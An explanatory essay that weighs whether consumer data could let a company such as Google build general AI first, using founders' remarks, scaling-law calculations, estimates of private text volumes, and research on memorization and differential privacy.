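# Could consumer data make a large company the first to build a truly intelligent AI system?

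## The argument and where it came from

Large consumer technology companies collect data from everyone who uses their products. Google logs what people search for and which results they open, Meta stores what they post and send on its social networks, and Amazon records what they look at and buy. For roughly twenty years, some technologists, executives and critics, most of them thinking of Google, have argued that this data will help determine who builds the first machine with general intelligence. Such a machine could do almost any intellectual task as well as a skilled person, including tasks that are new to it.

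The argument rests on the data-scale hypothesis, the claim that general intelligence comes mainly from training on enough data, so whoever holds the most data has the advantage. The hypothesis is appealing because today's chatbots learned to write by processing huge quantities of text, which a company with billions of users has. Whether it is the right text and whether the company can use it are separate questions, but people on both sides often confuse them.

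### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the first stage, the model works through a very large body of text and at each point gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives an error of 4.6. To lower the average over trillions of tokens, the model has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

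Post-training then shapes the model for particular abilities and conduct. Developers may train it on answers that people have written, or ask people which of two replies they prefer and adjust the model towards the replies they choose. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it according to a score for the result. Running a program can provide the score for a programming task, and checking the answer can provide it for a mathematics problem, so neither requires shopping records.

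"Consumer data" means the data a company gathers from people using its products: behavioural records, content they post or store, and usage data. These types of data differ from one another and from public text in ways that affect their value for training.

| Kind of data | What it contains | Who can get it | Likely use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Web pages, books and posts that anyone can read | Any company able to copy it, subject to copyright and website terms | Pre-training |
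| Behavioural records | Logs of what people search for, click, watch, buy or visit | The company that runs the service | Ranking and recommendation; the value for general ability is in dispute |
| Private content | Text, images and video that users store or send but do not publish, such as email | The company that stores it, within the law and its own promises | Pre-training, in principle |
| Usage data | Prompts, replies, corrections, and accepted or rejected suggestions from people working with an AI product | The company that runs the AI product | Mostly post-training |

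The categories overlap somewhat. A public YouTube video counts as consumer data because a user posted it, but anyone can watch it. Google's advantage with such videos is easier access to the whole collection.

### The six steps

Getting from "this company knows a great deal about people" to "this company will build general intelligence first" takes six steps.

1. General capability grows with training data. The main evidence is the scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of data it trained on.
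2. Large consumer companies hold data that others cannot get. Estimates of the text in email, messages and posts, set against the text on the open Web, show how big this advantage could be.
3. The data is of a useful kind. Researchers have trained models on clicks, views and purchases, and have measured how much a search engine gains from extra user data.
4. The companies may train on the data, and are able to. Privacy law and promises to users bear on this, as does the cost of training under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a trained model.
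5. Rivals have no substitute. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek began without large stores of consumer data, so their results are the most direct test. The conversations that AI companies now collect from their own users are a second one.
6. Therefore the companies with the most consumer data get there first. The records of Google and Meta show whether large holdings turned into a lead.

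The conclusion needs all five premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33 percent. They are not really independent, since unusual and useful data is also harder to replace, so the figure is only a rough indication of how much must be true for the argument to succeed.

The argument also assumes that data is the ingredient in shortest supply, though its defenders seldom say so. A company with plenty of data can still lose because it lacks chips, researchers or the willingness to take risks. Google could also come first for reasons unrelated to its users' data, so the conclusion could be true even if the argument for it is wrong. A milder version, that consumer data is one useful advantage among several, can still hold if one or two of the premises are false.

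### "Really making an AI"

Larry Page, who founded Google with Sergey Brin in 1998, talked about AI almost from the start. In an early profile, apparently from 1999, in Search Engine Land's *On Google's 21st birthday, a look back in time*, he said that doing the best job of search "requires artificial intelligence" because the engine must understand the question. He explained this more fully in an interview that Fortune (2025) dates to October 2000, available on Academy of Achievement's profile page *Larry Page*. He called AI "the ultimate version of Google". The ultimate search engine would understand everything on the Web and exactly what the user wanted, and could then answer any question, "because almost everything is on the Web". Page added that Google was nowhere near this and could only get closer incrementally.

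At a party in about 2002, Kevin Kelly, a writer and editor at the technology magazine Wired, asked Page why anyone would offer Web search for free when so many companies already did. Page replied, "Oh, we're really making an AI." Kelly told the story in Wired in 2014, so the wording of this famous line depends on his memory of a private conversation about twelve years earlier. Afflictor's *Oh, We're Really Making An AI* reproduces the passage.

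The gist is better supported. According to O'Reilly's biography *Google Speaks*, Page told a Stanford audience in May 2002 that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", computer scientists' term for a problem as hard as building general intelligence. The transcript of that session, Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), is so garbled that the key phrase appears as "official intelligence", but it still shows Page's reasoning that a search engine that can answer any question can do basically anything.

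Page returned to the subject in February 2007, in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Modha (2007), in *Google and AI*, noted Page's main claim, that AI would depend more on large amounts of computation than on clever algorithms. Page reasoned that the brain's algorithms are probably not very complicated, because human DNA compresses to about 600 megabytes, less than a modern operating system. In *Google Founder* (2007), a longer transcription on an internet forum, Page again equates perfect search with artificial intelligence "based on everything being on the Web".

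These remarks support the consumer-data argument less than their fame suggests. In them, Page never mentioned learning from what Google's users type, click or store. The data Page described was the Web, which anyone with enough computers could copy, and in 2007 Page stressed computation.

### Books for a machine to read

In October 2005, some Google engineers invited George Dyson, a historian of technology, to visit the company to mark sixty years since John von Neumann proposed building a digital computer. Google was then scanning library books on a large scale. In *Turing's Cathedral* (2005), Dyson reported that after his talk, one of his hosts said of the project, "We are scanning them to be read by an AI."

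Dyson did not name the host, and an engineer's aside is weak evidence of company policy. Still, the books fit the argument better than the Web does, because scanning is slow and expensive and a rival could not simply download the result. The books were not consumer data, though, and a consortium of publishers had already sued, an early sign that a company can hold material without being free to use it. Dyson's essay also includes a less famous remark about behaviour, that people "searching for meaningful things and following meaningful paths" would prepare the digital universe for programs that could act on what they found there.

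At about the same time, the journalist John Battelle was thinking about what users would have to accept. *How Search Drove Generative AI* (Battelle, 2026) republishes a passage from his book *The Search*, in which he wrote that users let companies learn from their data in aggregate and trust them not to identify anyone or intrude on their privacy. He then asked readers to imagine a search engine that could watch them as they used it. He doubted that either users or companies had worked out what so much trust implied.

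### More data against better models

The technical case came from three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, in an essay announced in March 2009 (Pereira, 2009). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* compares the Brown Corpus, a collection of one million English words that had once seemed large, with a trillion-word collection that Google released in 2006. The newer collection came from unfiltered Web pages and was full of broken sentences and spelling mistakes, but the researchers judged that its being a million times larger outweighed these faults.

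Speech recognition and machine translation at that time relied on n-grams, short runs of consecutive words. Software counted how often each run occurred and used the counts to estimate how likely a new sentence was. "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" concluded that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat more elaborate models with less. It also cited a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removed an unwanted object from a photograph and filled the hole with pixels from other photographs. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to draw on, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions.

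Their explanation of why translation succeeded is more useful for judging consumer data. News agencies and the European Union translate documents every day, so people had already produced vast numbers of examples of the task the machine was to learn. Where no such record existed, researchers had to pay skilled annotators. By this reasoning, data is valuable when it records people doing the task a machine is meant to learn, and search logs record people searching. Halevy and colleagues did give one example of learning something more from the logs. Marius Paşca had used queries such as "Apple Computer stock price" to work out that stock price is an attribute of companies. Across thousands of classes of things, the ten best attributes were right 90 percent of the time.

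The essay's argument was not about general intelligence. It said that Google's trillion words could support a complete model "for certain tasks", if someone could work out how to extract it. Google had also released the word counts to outsiders, so the data in the essay's best example was not exclusive to the company. The success of pre-training has since supported the advice to learn from plentiful raw text. The preference for simple models has held up less well, since the neural networks that now predict the next token are far more complex than a table of counts.

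### Kelly's version

Kelly made users' behaviour central to the argument. *A new kind of mind* (Bownds, 2009) quotes his January 2009 forecast that AI would grow on the Web and learn more as people used it, which would lead them to use it more. In this feedback loop, users' data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. If such a loop is strong enough, an early lead in users becomes permanent.

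The Wired article, which History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World* dates to 27 October 2014, applied the idea to Google. Kelly wrote that "Google is using search to make its AI better". He thought it was backward to explain the company's purchase of 14 AI and robotics firms as a way to improve search, even though search brought in 80 percent of its revenue. In his account, every query and every click on a result helped train the AI. For example, a person who searched for pictures of the Easter Bunny and clicked on the best one taught the AI what an Easter Bunny looks like. Kelly forecast that Google's main product would be AI instead of search by 2024.

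Kelly later moved his forecast to 2026. His book *The Inevitable* (2016) reuses much of the article, as Sivers's reading notes, also titled *The Inevitable*, show. In the book, Kelly likens learning algorithms to a rocket engine and data to the fuel. Blockworks' *The many, many architects of AI* (2025) quotes the 2016 wording, which has the new date and lowers the count of daily queries from 12.1 billion to three billion. Both forecasts look ten years ahead from publication, so the date probably changed more because the text was republished than because of any new evidence.

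The Easter Bunny example describes a real mechanism, in which a click on a picture works as a label that Google gets for free. But the label records only which picture suits a phrase, and matching pictures to phrases is a much narrower task than drafting a contract or finding the flaw in a proof. Kelly did not claim that search data leads to general intelligence. In the 2014 article, Kelly predicted that 99 percent of the AI people would meet over the following decade would be narrow specialists, and preferred that outcome. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), Kelly even questioned whether human intelligence is as general as people like to think.

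Later writers went further, usually by adding to the list of assets. *Get ready for Google search powered by artificial intelligence* (2015), an article by Hays, an advertising agency executive, attributed Google's strength to massive data combined with massive computing power. *Google's AI Vision*, a May 2025 article in the newsletter Every, listed YouTube, Android, Maps, Gmail and Google's own chips as all serving the goal of general intelligence. Such lists mix data with computing power and distribution, so they cannot show which asset gives Google its advantage.

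### Two dissents, one from a founder

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran a small company called Novamente, spoke at Google in 2007 and came away thinking that Google had no serious project to build general intelligence. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007), he recalled how Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had introduced the talk. Norvig said that Larry Page had asked whether Google should be doing something about "Strong AI". Norvig had then entered human-level intelligence in the project-planning software for the year 2030, and within an hour somebody had added a Macintosh version, due ninety days after that.

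Goertzel's serious complaint was that Google treated AI as a matter of good programming and large amounts of data, such as text, ad clicks and maps. He thought general intelligence was "a deep conceptual problem" about how cognition works. Data would be necessary, but a team that concentrated on it would end up building something else. He was promoting a rival approach at the time, and language models have since got much further on engineering and text than he expected, which counts against the strong form of his view. Their success supports the first premise, that more data is valuable, but not the claim that the data must come from consumers.

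Brin's dissent is more recent and more surprising. When a student at Stanford asked him in December 2025 what would come next once companies ran out of data and computing power, he replied that better algorithms had already contributed more than scaling over the previous decade or so (*Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). People notice scaling, he said, because they can see the data centres going up. If he is right, more data helps but has not been the main source of progress, and a company with less of it can make up ground through better methods.

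Brin also said that Google's researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, but that the company then failed to take it seriously. It invested too little in computing power and was afraid to release chatbots because they say dumb things, while OpenAI went ahead. Google had its search logs, Gmail and YouTube throughout that period, so consumer data alone did not produce the first popular chatbot. When Brin explained why Google had stayed competitive, he named its long history of research, its chips, its data centres and its algorithms, but not consumer data. He had reason to emphasise engineering because he was speaking at an engineering school, and little reason to boast about users' data while Google was under scrutiny over privacy. His account still carries weight because he knows what data Google holds.

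### What "truly intelligent" and "first" mean

People who ask which company will build a truly intelligent machine may mean either of two things by "truly intelligent." One is skilled performance across almost all intellectual tasks, however the machine acquired the skill. Page's ultimate search engine, able to answer any question, is close to this. More data can help a company build this kind of machine, because each new subject or type of problem in the training data widens what the model can do.

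The other is the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently, from a few examples or a short explanation. A huge store of data is much weaker evidence of this ability. Halevy and colleagues recommended memorization where data is plentiful, and suggested that for many tasks a billion or so examples amount to a nearly complete set of the cases that matter. A machine built that way could be very skilled and still be unable to handle a new kind of problem. Data could still be valuable, since broad pre-training may also make a model quicker to learn new things. But variety should matter more than volume, so ten billion similar clicks would add little. The definition of general intelligence used above requires both wide skill and the ability to cope with the unfamiliar.

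"First" is harder to define, because people haven't agreed on the point at which a machine qualifies. Brin said in 2025 that nobody knows how smart a machine can be or whether intelligence has a ceiling. Without an agreed threshold, the practical substitute is to ask which company leads in general capability, or whose frontier models (the most capable models in general use at a given time) do best over a wide range of tasks. If consumer data were decisive, the companies that hold the most of it should be ahead by now, or at least gaining on the others.

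The substitute is imperfect because the lead can change within months, companies may not release their best models, and today's leader could stall well short of general intelligence. A company with a lot of consumer data may also lead because of its chips or researchers, so its rank means little without evidence of how much of the data it used and what difference that made.

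## How much text the large platforms hold

The first two premises of the argument are that more training data makes a more capable model and that consumer companies hold text nobody else can get. Researchers have made rough estimates for both. Even a huge private store of text gives a company an advantage only if the extra text still lowers a model's error by a useful amount.

### Public text

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) that people have made about 300 trillion tokens of usable text public, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80 percent chance that language models would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032. Many developers train a fairly small model on more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. This would use up the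 text sooner, by 2027 if the ratio of text to model size were five times the efficient one.

The method is in a longer paper of the same name, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the group revised for the new estimate. They searched Google for 100 words whose frequency in ordinary Web text they knew, and used the number of results to estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens. They judged that only 10 to 40 percent of Web text was good enough to train on, then multiplied that amount by up to five because training on the same text several times can improve a model. The 300 trillion therefore includes repetition. By the same figures, the good text counted once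 is between 50 and 200 trillion tokens.

Training sets with published sizes are smaller than that. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 model in 2024. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human work. Inkling, which the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, was trained on 45 trillion tokens, but that total includes images, audio and video as well as text, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Villalobos and colleagues had found that the datasets of notable models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have grown to about 100 trillion by mid-2026. Growth seems to have slowed, but this is hard to confirm because the makers of some leading models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, did not publish the size of their training sets.

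Microsoft's numbers suggest that it was limited more by the supply of good text than by the number of pages it could collect. Willison (2026) quotes the company's technical report, which describes a crawl of 1.2 trillion Web pages, cut to 794 billion after Microsoft removed adult sites, pirated material and other unwanted domains. If those pages matched Epoch AI's average page length, they held roughly 1,400 trillion tokens. Microsoft trained on 30 trillion tokens from all its sources together, equal to about 2 percent of that total. Many of the pages were surely duplicates or machine-written, and Microsoft filtered for both.

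### Facebook's posts and the world's email

In 2024 the blog Educating Silicon tried to add up all the text in the world, including text on private servers. The table compares the blog's figures, in tokens, with Epoch AI's.

| Store of text | Educating Silicon | Villalobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Good public Web text, counted once | 60–160 trillion | About 50–200 trillion |
| Facebook | 140 trillion (posts) | 100 trillion (posts and comments) |
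| Stored instant messages | 650 trillion | Over 1,000 trillion |
| Email | 1,200 trillion (about five years' worth) | 625 trillion (one year's worth) |

The Facebook estimate, for example, starts from the company's 2015 report that its search engine covered two trillion posts. Facebook had averaged about 600 million users over its first decade, which works out to 0.9 posts per user per day. Educating Silicon assumed that people kept posting at the same rate, which gives about six trillion posts by 2024. At 17.5 words a post, that makes 105 trillion words, or 140 trillion tokens.

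Nearly every step of the blog's estimate is open to doubt. Posting has probably slowed, and if it had stopped altogether in 2015, the total would be only 47 trillion tokens. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out replies and assumes an average of 1.5 billion users after 2015, although Facebook grew from 1.5 billion to about three billion over that period.

Villalobos and colleagues instead assumed three billion users who each wrote one post and five comments a month for ten years, with 60 tokens to a post and 26 to a comment. That gives about 70 trillion tokens, which they rounded up to 100 trillion. This total is close to the previous one partly by luck, because the previous estimate depends on six trillion posts and this one on fewer than 400 billion. A third check is Mark Zuckerberg's boast, mentioned by Educating Silicon, that Meta's data is larger than all of Common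 Crawl, a public archive of web pages that Epoch AI puts at 130 trillion tokens.

The amount of text in email is even harder to estimate. Educating Silicon started with 350 billion messages a day, a widely repeated figure with no clear source. It removed spam, then cut the remainder by three quarters because a message sent to several people is counted several times, which left 11 billion messages a day. At 50 words each, with five years of mail in the average account, the total is 900 trillion words. Estimates of the share of spam run from 50 to 85 percent. The blog used the high end, and using the low end would more than triple the total.

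Even with errors that large, the second premise holds for raw volume. Educating Silicon estimates that Gmail alone holds about 400 trillion tokens, nearly nine times Inkling's training set. Private software contains perhaps another 20 trillion tokens, compared with less than one trillion for public code, though some of the private code is probably lost.

The advantage looks smaller given how fast developers were using up text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding all the closed platforms and messaging services to the indexed Web would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. No single company could add all that text, because competing firms hold different parts of it. Privacy also limits how each firm can use the data it holds. Microsoft stores a good deal of the world's email, yet it kept private customer data out of MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training unless customers had opted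 in or an agreement allowed it, according to zrss's reading notes on the company's report, *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*.

### What more text does to a model's error

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

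L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, the −log *p* measure described earlier. *N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of training tokens.

- *E* is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Language is partly unpredictable, since a sentence can go on in several reasonable ways.
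- *A/N^α* is the error due to the model's being too small to represent all the patterns in the text. It shrinks as the model grows.
- *B/D^β* is the error due to having trained on too little text. The exponent β sets how fast it shrinks. At β = 0.28, ten times as much text cuts this term by a little under half.

Hoffmann's group tested the formula's implication that developers were building models too large for their training data. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens and compared it with Gopher, an earlier model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a quarter as much text. Both models took the same amount of computation to train. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

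In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found a fault in the fit. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got different constants. One of the lead researchers on the original work confirmed that the fault arose because the fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding also made the published constants less accurate.

Suppose a company has a model with a trillion parameters and 45 trillion tokens of text, and then adds Facebook's 140 trillion, for a total of 185 trillion. The formula gives these results:

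| | 2022 constants | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| *A* and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| *B* and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Error from model size | 0.0338 | 0.0323 |
| Error from limited text, 45 trillion tokens | 0.0618 | 0.0211 |
| Error from limited text, 185 trillion tokens | 0.0416 | 0.0126 |
| Fall in total error | 0.0202 | 0.0085 |

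Facebook's posts lower the predicted error by about 0.02 with the original 2022 constants (0.018 if the constants are unrounded) and by about 0.009 with the newer ones. With the newer constants, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token would rise from about 15.4 to 15.5 percent. Computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the larger run needs about four times as much.

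That sounds negligible because most of the total error is the floor *E*, which no amount of training can remove. The extra text removes about a sixth of the error that training can remove by the newer constants, and about a fifth by the older ones. With either set of constants, the gain from Facebook's posts is between a third and a half of the gap the same formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose scores on the exam questions differed by more than seven points. A company would welcome such a gain, but it is far smaller than the difference between a chatbot and general intelligence.

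Whether the posts are the best use of the money depends on which fit is used. A company could instead use the same fourfold increase in computation to train a model four times as large, with no new text. By the 2024 constants, this lowers the error by about 0.013, which is more than Facebook's posts achieve. By the 2022 constants, the posts lower it by 0.020 and the larger model by 0.013. The 2024 constants also imply that, for a model with a trillion parameters and 45 trillion tokens already in use, unlimited extra text could lower the error by only 0.021.

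These results extrapolate an old formula far beyond the data used to fit it. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters and the longest runs used about 500 billion tokens, so the example has some 60 times as many parameters and 370 times as many tokens. The formula's constants are also uncertain. A refit to 217 of the smaller runs in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) put β between 0.44 and 0.46, which would cut the gain from Facebook's posts to about 0.004. The formula also describes models that use every parameter for every token, whereas Inkling uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters at a time (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The formula is best treated as historical, though it still correctly shows that each addition of text helps less than the one before.

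### Using the same text again

Hoffmann's formula is for models trained on each piece of text once. A rival without Facebook's posts can train on its own 45 trillion tokens four times, using about as much computation as one pass through 185 trillion. In research that Villalobos and colleagues drew on, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repetition could make up for losing up to three quarters of the training text. The first repeat helps almost as much as new text, and each later one helps less.

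Too much repetition does harm, because the model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this by training hundreds of small models for up to 16 passes over the same text. They added a penalty to Hoffmann's formula which, in its simplest version, is

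P × R × N/U

where *R* is the number of repeats, *U* is the number of distinct tokens and *P* is a fitted constant. The harm is worse for large models with little text, and in their more detailed fits each extra pass does more damage than the last. They then used the new formula to choose a training plan. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed computing budget, Hoffmann's formula recommended a model of 700 million parameters and ten passes. Theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and it did better both at predicting text and on a set of 19 language tasks.

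For a model with a trillion parameters and 45 trillion distinct training tokens, the ratio *N/U* is about 0.02, compared with 4.4 in that winning run. Repeating the data a few times should therefore do only mild harm, provided the pattern holds in models hundreds of times larger than any Lovelace and colleagues trained. They also found that they could reduce the harm by about 70 percent with much stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages memorizing by pulling a model's parameters towards zero.

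Other researchers are looking for ways to get more from a fixed supply of text, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good writing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined stronger controls on memorization with ensembling, which averages the predictions of several models trained on the same text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) uses the same approach and argues that developers should retune the training settings as models grow, whereas earlier work kept them fixed. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), models trained on repeated text did better when they processed it in smaller batches, even when training time was limited. These methods require no new text, so they weaken the fifth premise, that rivals have no substitute.

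Synthetic text, written by a model, is another possible substitute. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Meta researchers trained more than 1,000 models to compare it with ordinary Web text. When a third of the training text was Web pages rephrased by a model and the rest was ordinary pages, models reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained only on ordinary pages, at the larger data budgets. Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary text, and textbook-style text alone did notably worse on many subjects. So synthetic text can greatly extend a collection of human writing without replacing it. The rephrasing doesn't require a leading model, since generators larger than about eight billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text. Although Meta has Facebook's posts, its researchers got this result by rephrasing pages from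 the open Web.

### Whether a private token is worth a public one

The worked example generously counts a Facebook post as equal, token for token, to the text a developer would otherwise choose. WhatsApp messages average under six words and often make no sense without the message before. Villalobos and colleagues thought that social media text was probably much worse for training than Web text, and noted that the quality of messages is poorly documented. If 10 to 40 percent of Facebook's posts were good enough, the same share they used for the Web, the posts would add 14 to 56 trillion usable tokens. Error would then fall by 0.002 to 0.005, using the 2024 constants.

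Developers already act as though good text is worth more than additional text. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but used only about a fifth of the news articles they had. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment on Web text in which using the remaining material had no apparent benefit over repeating the best 10 percent. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* reports a similar 2025 result from Fang and colleagues, in which repeated training on filtered text, with the right weight decay, could beat training on a collection ten times larger that contained it.

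A defender of the data-scale hypothesis could argue that private text is valuable for what it covers, regardless of its average quality. Work email records people negotiating, planning, correcting each other and changing their minds, and much of this never reaches the Web. Halevy and colleagues' explanation for the success of machine translation, that people had already left a record of the task, supports this argument. Private code is even more promising because it records skilled work in a form that a computer can test. The argument is plausible, but it would give the advantage to whoever holds records of skilled work, rather than whoever holds the most text. A company with 140 trillion tokens of everyday personal messages might have fewer such records than a smaller firm with a good archive of engineering projects.

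The formula cannot settle this, because it treats all tokens alike. Hoffmann's group found that the best balance between model size and amount of text was much the same for Web pages and computer code, but this does not mean that training on one improves a model's performance on the other. A model trained on chat will get better at predicting chat, but the volume of chat alone does not show how much better the model will get at law or physics.

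Models that predict text with lower error are usually more capable, but not always. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every collection the researchers tried, and it scored higher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects. It did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic, which are close to what most people mean by reasoning. In two of Lovelace and colleagues' comparisons, the model that predicted text better did slightly worse on the language tasks. Prediction error is an average over every token, most of them routine, so a model can lower it without improving on the few tokens that determine whether it solves a hard problem.

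### What children learn from

People learn to talk and reason from far less language than any of these collections contain. Educating Silicon estimates that a child has heard 25 to 50 million words by the age of five, and that a keen reader has taken in 100 to 200 million by twenty. Inkling's training set is about a million times larger than the child's total and more than 200,000 times larger than the reader's. A hundred and fifty million words would fill about 1,700 books, which any laboratory can buy. If general intelligence needs no more language than that, today's models need a better way of learning, and whoever finds one will have little use for Facebook's posts. Evolution gives a child a head start, but the human genome, which Page put at about 600 megabytes compressed, is far too small to hold the equivalent of trillions of tokens.

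Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, replies that children get little text but an enormous amount of sensory data. In talks and interviews in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, or roughly 10^15 bytes in total. The largest language models of the time had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, around a fiftieth as much. LeCun concluded that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence and that machines must also learn from something like video.

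His comparison depends on how much text a second of sight is equivalent to. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier. Villalobos and colleagues counted a second of video as about 30 tokens of text, a rough midpoint between much lower and much higher figures. At that rate, a four-year-old's 16,000 hours come to 1.7 billion tokens, about 26,000 times less than Inkling's training set. People blind from birth also grow up fully intelligent, so vision cannot be essential, although touch, hearing and movement may substitute for it.

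If LeCun is right, companies that hold video have an advantage, above all Google through YouTube. But his argument also suggests that the required amount is small. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so a child's 16,000 hours arrive in about half an hour. A rival could film that much in a month with a few dozen cameras. A child also acts on the world and sees what happens, which a model mostly cannot do with uploaded video.

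YouTube has a variety of video that a rival could not easily film, including years of people repairing engines, teaching chemistry and arguing. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all the video on the Web is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens. They attributed 100 trillion of those to YouTube, although the inputs they give for YouTube multiply to nearly 300 trillion. They also said that most of the useful information might be in the spoken words. Educating Silicon estimates that the speech in YouTube's public videos comes to only about seven trillion tokens, less than a sixth of Inkling's training set, so a large advantage for Google would have to come from what models can learn from the pictures.

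## Training on private messages

Email and messages make up the largest part of private text. A company that trained on them would have to deal with language models sometimes repeating their training text word for word, which matters much more for a medical letter than for a news article.

### How models memorize

A model can predict the next token in most sentences from general patterns of language and fact. Those patterns don't determine the digits of a phone number, so the model can lower its error on those digits only by storing the number in its parameters.

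*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that researchers who could only send prompts to a model recovered hundreds of training passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive. Later experiments found that memorization rises consistently with model size and with how often a passage occurs in the training data. Repetition probably makes email more prone to memorization, because replies quote earlier messages and signatures recur in every message.

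Developers add safeguards to commercial models, but these do not fully prevent the models from reproducing their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered varying amounts of text from books using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. A well-known book is easier to extract than one person's email because the Web contains many copies and quotations of the book.

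Such experiments can also overstate the problem, because a capable model will repeat almost any passage that its prompt contains, even one it never trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on similar text from outside the training data and comparing the results. Even a careful test covers only the prompts that the researchers tried, so a company that wanted to train on two billion people's mail would need a guarantee that holds for any prompt.

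### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the usual form of such a guarantee. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's data. Training involves some randomness, so either set could produce many different models. A training method *A* satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible outcomes *O*,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

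The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any outcome. The parameter δ (delta) allows a small additional change beyond that limit. If both were zero, the model could not learn from anyone's data.

At ε = 2, ignoring δ, the probability of any outcome changes by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without one woman's email had a one in 1,000 chance of producing a certain sentence. With her email included, the chance could be at most 7.4 in 1,000. The same limit means that someone who starts out thinking there is an even chance the company used her email can become at most 88 percent sure by studying the model. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows, and at ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000.

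McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe the standard way to train a model under this limit:

1. The software picks a random batch of examples. For each one separately, it calculates the change to the model's parameters that would improve the prediction.
2. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no single example can move the model far.
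3. It averages the changes and adds random noise to every parameter, which hides whether any particular example was in the batch.
4. It updates the model with the noisy average. An accounting program works out the total privacy loss over all the steps, and the developers set the noise high enough to keep that total within their chosen ε and δ.

Handling each example separately takes considerably more memory and time than ordinary training.

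### Gboard

Google already trains on private typing in Gboard, its keyboard app for phones, which suggests the next word as people write. It uses federated learning, in which each phone trains a copy of the model on what its owner types and sends back only the resulting changes. Google's servers combine the changes from many phones. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) explains that the typed text itself stays on the phone.

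Training a model on the phone and sending the company only the changes to the model does not by itself keep the text private. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed that someone who sees those changes can recover the typed words with high accuracy, and often the sentences too. Adding noise on the phone did not stop their attack.

Google has since added differential privacy to the training. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported more than twenty Gboard models trained this way, and said that all future neural language models for the keyboard would need the same protection. They measured privacy loss on another scale, with values of 0.2 to 2, which the standard conversion puts at an ε of roughly 4.5 to 15.6 if δ is one in ten billion. The formal guarantee is weak for some of the models,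 since an ε of 15.6 allows one user's data to change the probability of a training result by a factor of about six million.

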